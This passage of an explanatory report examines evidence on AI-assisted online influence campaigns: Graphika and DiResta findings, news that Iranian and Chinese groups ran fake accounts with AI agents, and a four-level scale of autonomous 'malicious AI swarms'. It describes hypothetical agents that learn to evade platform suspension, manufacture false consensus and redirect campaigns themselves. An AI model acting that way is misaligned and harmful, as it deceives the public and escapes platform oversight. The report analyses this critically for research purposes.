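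The reports are evidence of coordination, but they do not measure how many votes it won. Georgescu's late rise is consistent with a large effect, but also with many voters liking his videos and bots only adding to the numbers. The influencers make the bots' effect harder to isolate, because they were real people with real audiences and could have persuaded voters without help from bots.

The annulment doesn't show that the accounts changed the outcome, because a court can annul an election when a campaign broke the rules without establishing that the result would otherwise have been different. To estimate the effect, researchers would have needed the same voters' answers before and after the campaign and a record of what TikTok had shown them, similar to the American data from 2016.

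### What AI has changed for propagandists

Researchers are more confident about how AI affects the production of propaganda than about how it affects readers. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that campaigns had become faster and larger. They note that experts had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated, and in the subtitle they call the material "AI slop".

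DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, rates the quality of AI-assisted campaigns somewhat more favourably. She describes Iranian propagandists who used the AI model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor at a Russian state outlet who used it to produce articles. As of October 2026, she thinks AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but is uncertain whether they influence public opinion.

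In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had started using AI. The site published more articles after the change, apparently because of AI, and a survey experiment detected no drop in how credible readers found them.

This helps explain why propagandists use AI, but it doesn't show that the campaign worked, because publishing twice as many articles achieves nothing if nobody visits the website. The study was also about website articles, which a campaign would still need bots, influencers or ordinary users to spread.

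### Whether campaigns now run themselves

Two accounts from autumn 2026 appear to disagree about how far automation has gone. In September, the New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to run social media accounts. In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

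The news reports use "autonomous" to describe what an agent can do without help. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) applies the word to agents that can carry out online tasks. The groups built these agents from freely available Chinese models. IsraelInfo's *NYT*, a Russian-language summary of the investigation, describes software that opens fake accounts, writes content to order and runs operations with almost no human involvement. It describes the first attempts as still crude.

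Schroeder and colleagues set a much higher standard. For them a swarm consists of several AI agents that keep their identities or roles over time, share information, adapt to how people respond and divide up the work among themselves. They arrange campaigns in four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Many false accounts have distinct personalities, but people still direct them.
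3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement and coordinate with one another, with less human supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and keep it going by themselves.

An operator might tell a program to open 2,000 accounts and have them praise Iran's foreign policy in different words. If the program did this overnight without further help, a newspaper could fairly call it autonomous, but the campaign would be at the second level if the accounts kept posting the same arguments regardless of how people reacted. It would reach the third if the agents detected that posts about fuel prices got more replies and switched to that subject. It would reach the fourth if they selected winning over American students as a better aim and reorganised the accounts accordingly.

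Both claims can therefore be right. Agents in Iran and China may have run false accounts with little supervision, but nobody has clearly shown that such agents sustain and redirect a large campaign by themselves. Schroeder and colleagues call their fourth level speculative.

The number of accounts doesn't show whether a network is a swarm. Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026) (Hebrew for "The new bot army") reports that agents set up and operated thousands of false accounts, and that the Iranian network posed as Americans. But fox8 had more than a thousand accounts in 2023 and would not qualify as a swarm on this evidence. To place a network on the scale, investigators would need to know what instructions the operators gave and how often they stepped in. Posts alone seldom reveal this, since an agent and an employee could both start posting about fuel prices on the same day.

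Some of the reported activity may not have been a campaign. Walla reports that the Israeli company IntelEye confirmed it had used the Chinese model DeepSeek, but said this was defensive research and that it doesn't run influence campaigns.

A network's autonomy also has little to do with how many people it persuades. Automation saves wages, so an operator can run more accounts for the same money, but X's removal of 200,000 accounts shows how little extra accounts can achieve if the platform suspends them before anyone follows them. Adaptation could matter more, because an agent that learns which posts help an account avoid suspension and which attract followers might solve the problem that the data centre accounts failed to solve.

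### Forecasts about swarms

The strongest warnings are forecasts of what such systems might do. In January 2026, Schroeder and a different group of researchers warned in *Science* that malicious swarms could be much more capable than earlier botnets. They expected swarms to be able to enter online communities, keep a story consistent across thousands of false accounts, and adjust it to whatever draws the most engagement. They saw the main danger as false consensus, where a community comes to think that most of its members hold an opinion because software has made it look popular.

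Some experimental evidence supports this mechanism. In the Magpie Social experiment, a few covert accounts changed how much people thought Americans agreed with each other. But nobody knows whether a swarm could do the same in a large community whose members have known one another for years.

Schroeder and colleagues predict in the October paper that mixed operations will come first, with AI writing and translating while people supply judgement, local knowledge and established accounts. This seems likely, because a respected local commentator already has the followers that a new bot lacks. Mixed operations would also make bots and trolls even harder to tell apart. If an influencer picks one of fifty machine-written posts and publishes it under a real name, there is no automated account for a bot detector to find.

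The October paper is mainly about Africa, where the direct reach of such campaigns would be limited for now. An estimated 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news in 38 African countries surveyed. But many journalists, politicians and teachers are online. A radio presenter who mistakes a manufactured trend for public opinion could pass it on to listeners who have never used X, and those listeners might never see a correction posted online.

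Language models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so the posts they write for a campaign may contain errors that give them away. But the software that platforms use to detect false accounts and hate speech also works less well in those languages, so Schroeder and colleagues caution against treating a rare language as protection. They also note that small models on ordinary computers can already write short political messages in the voice of an invented person, but that nobody has tested them in a real coordinated campaign.

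Finding out whether newer campaigns change opinions would take another study like the one on 2016. Researchers would again need voters who share their account names and answer several surveys, the posts from every account those voters follow, and a list of the accounts that belonged to the campaign. Twitter published such lists for the Russian accounts. X did not name the 200 accounts it accused in August 2026, and it stopped giving researchers free access to posts in 2023.
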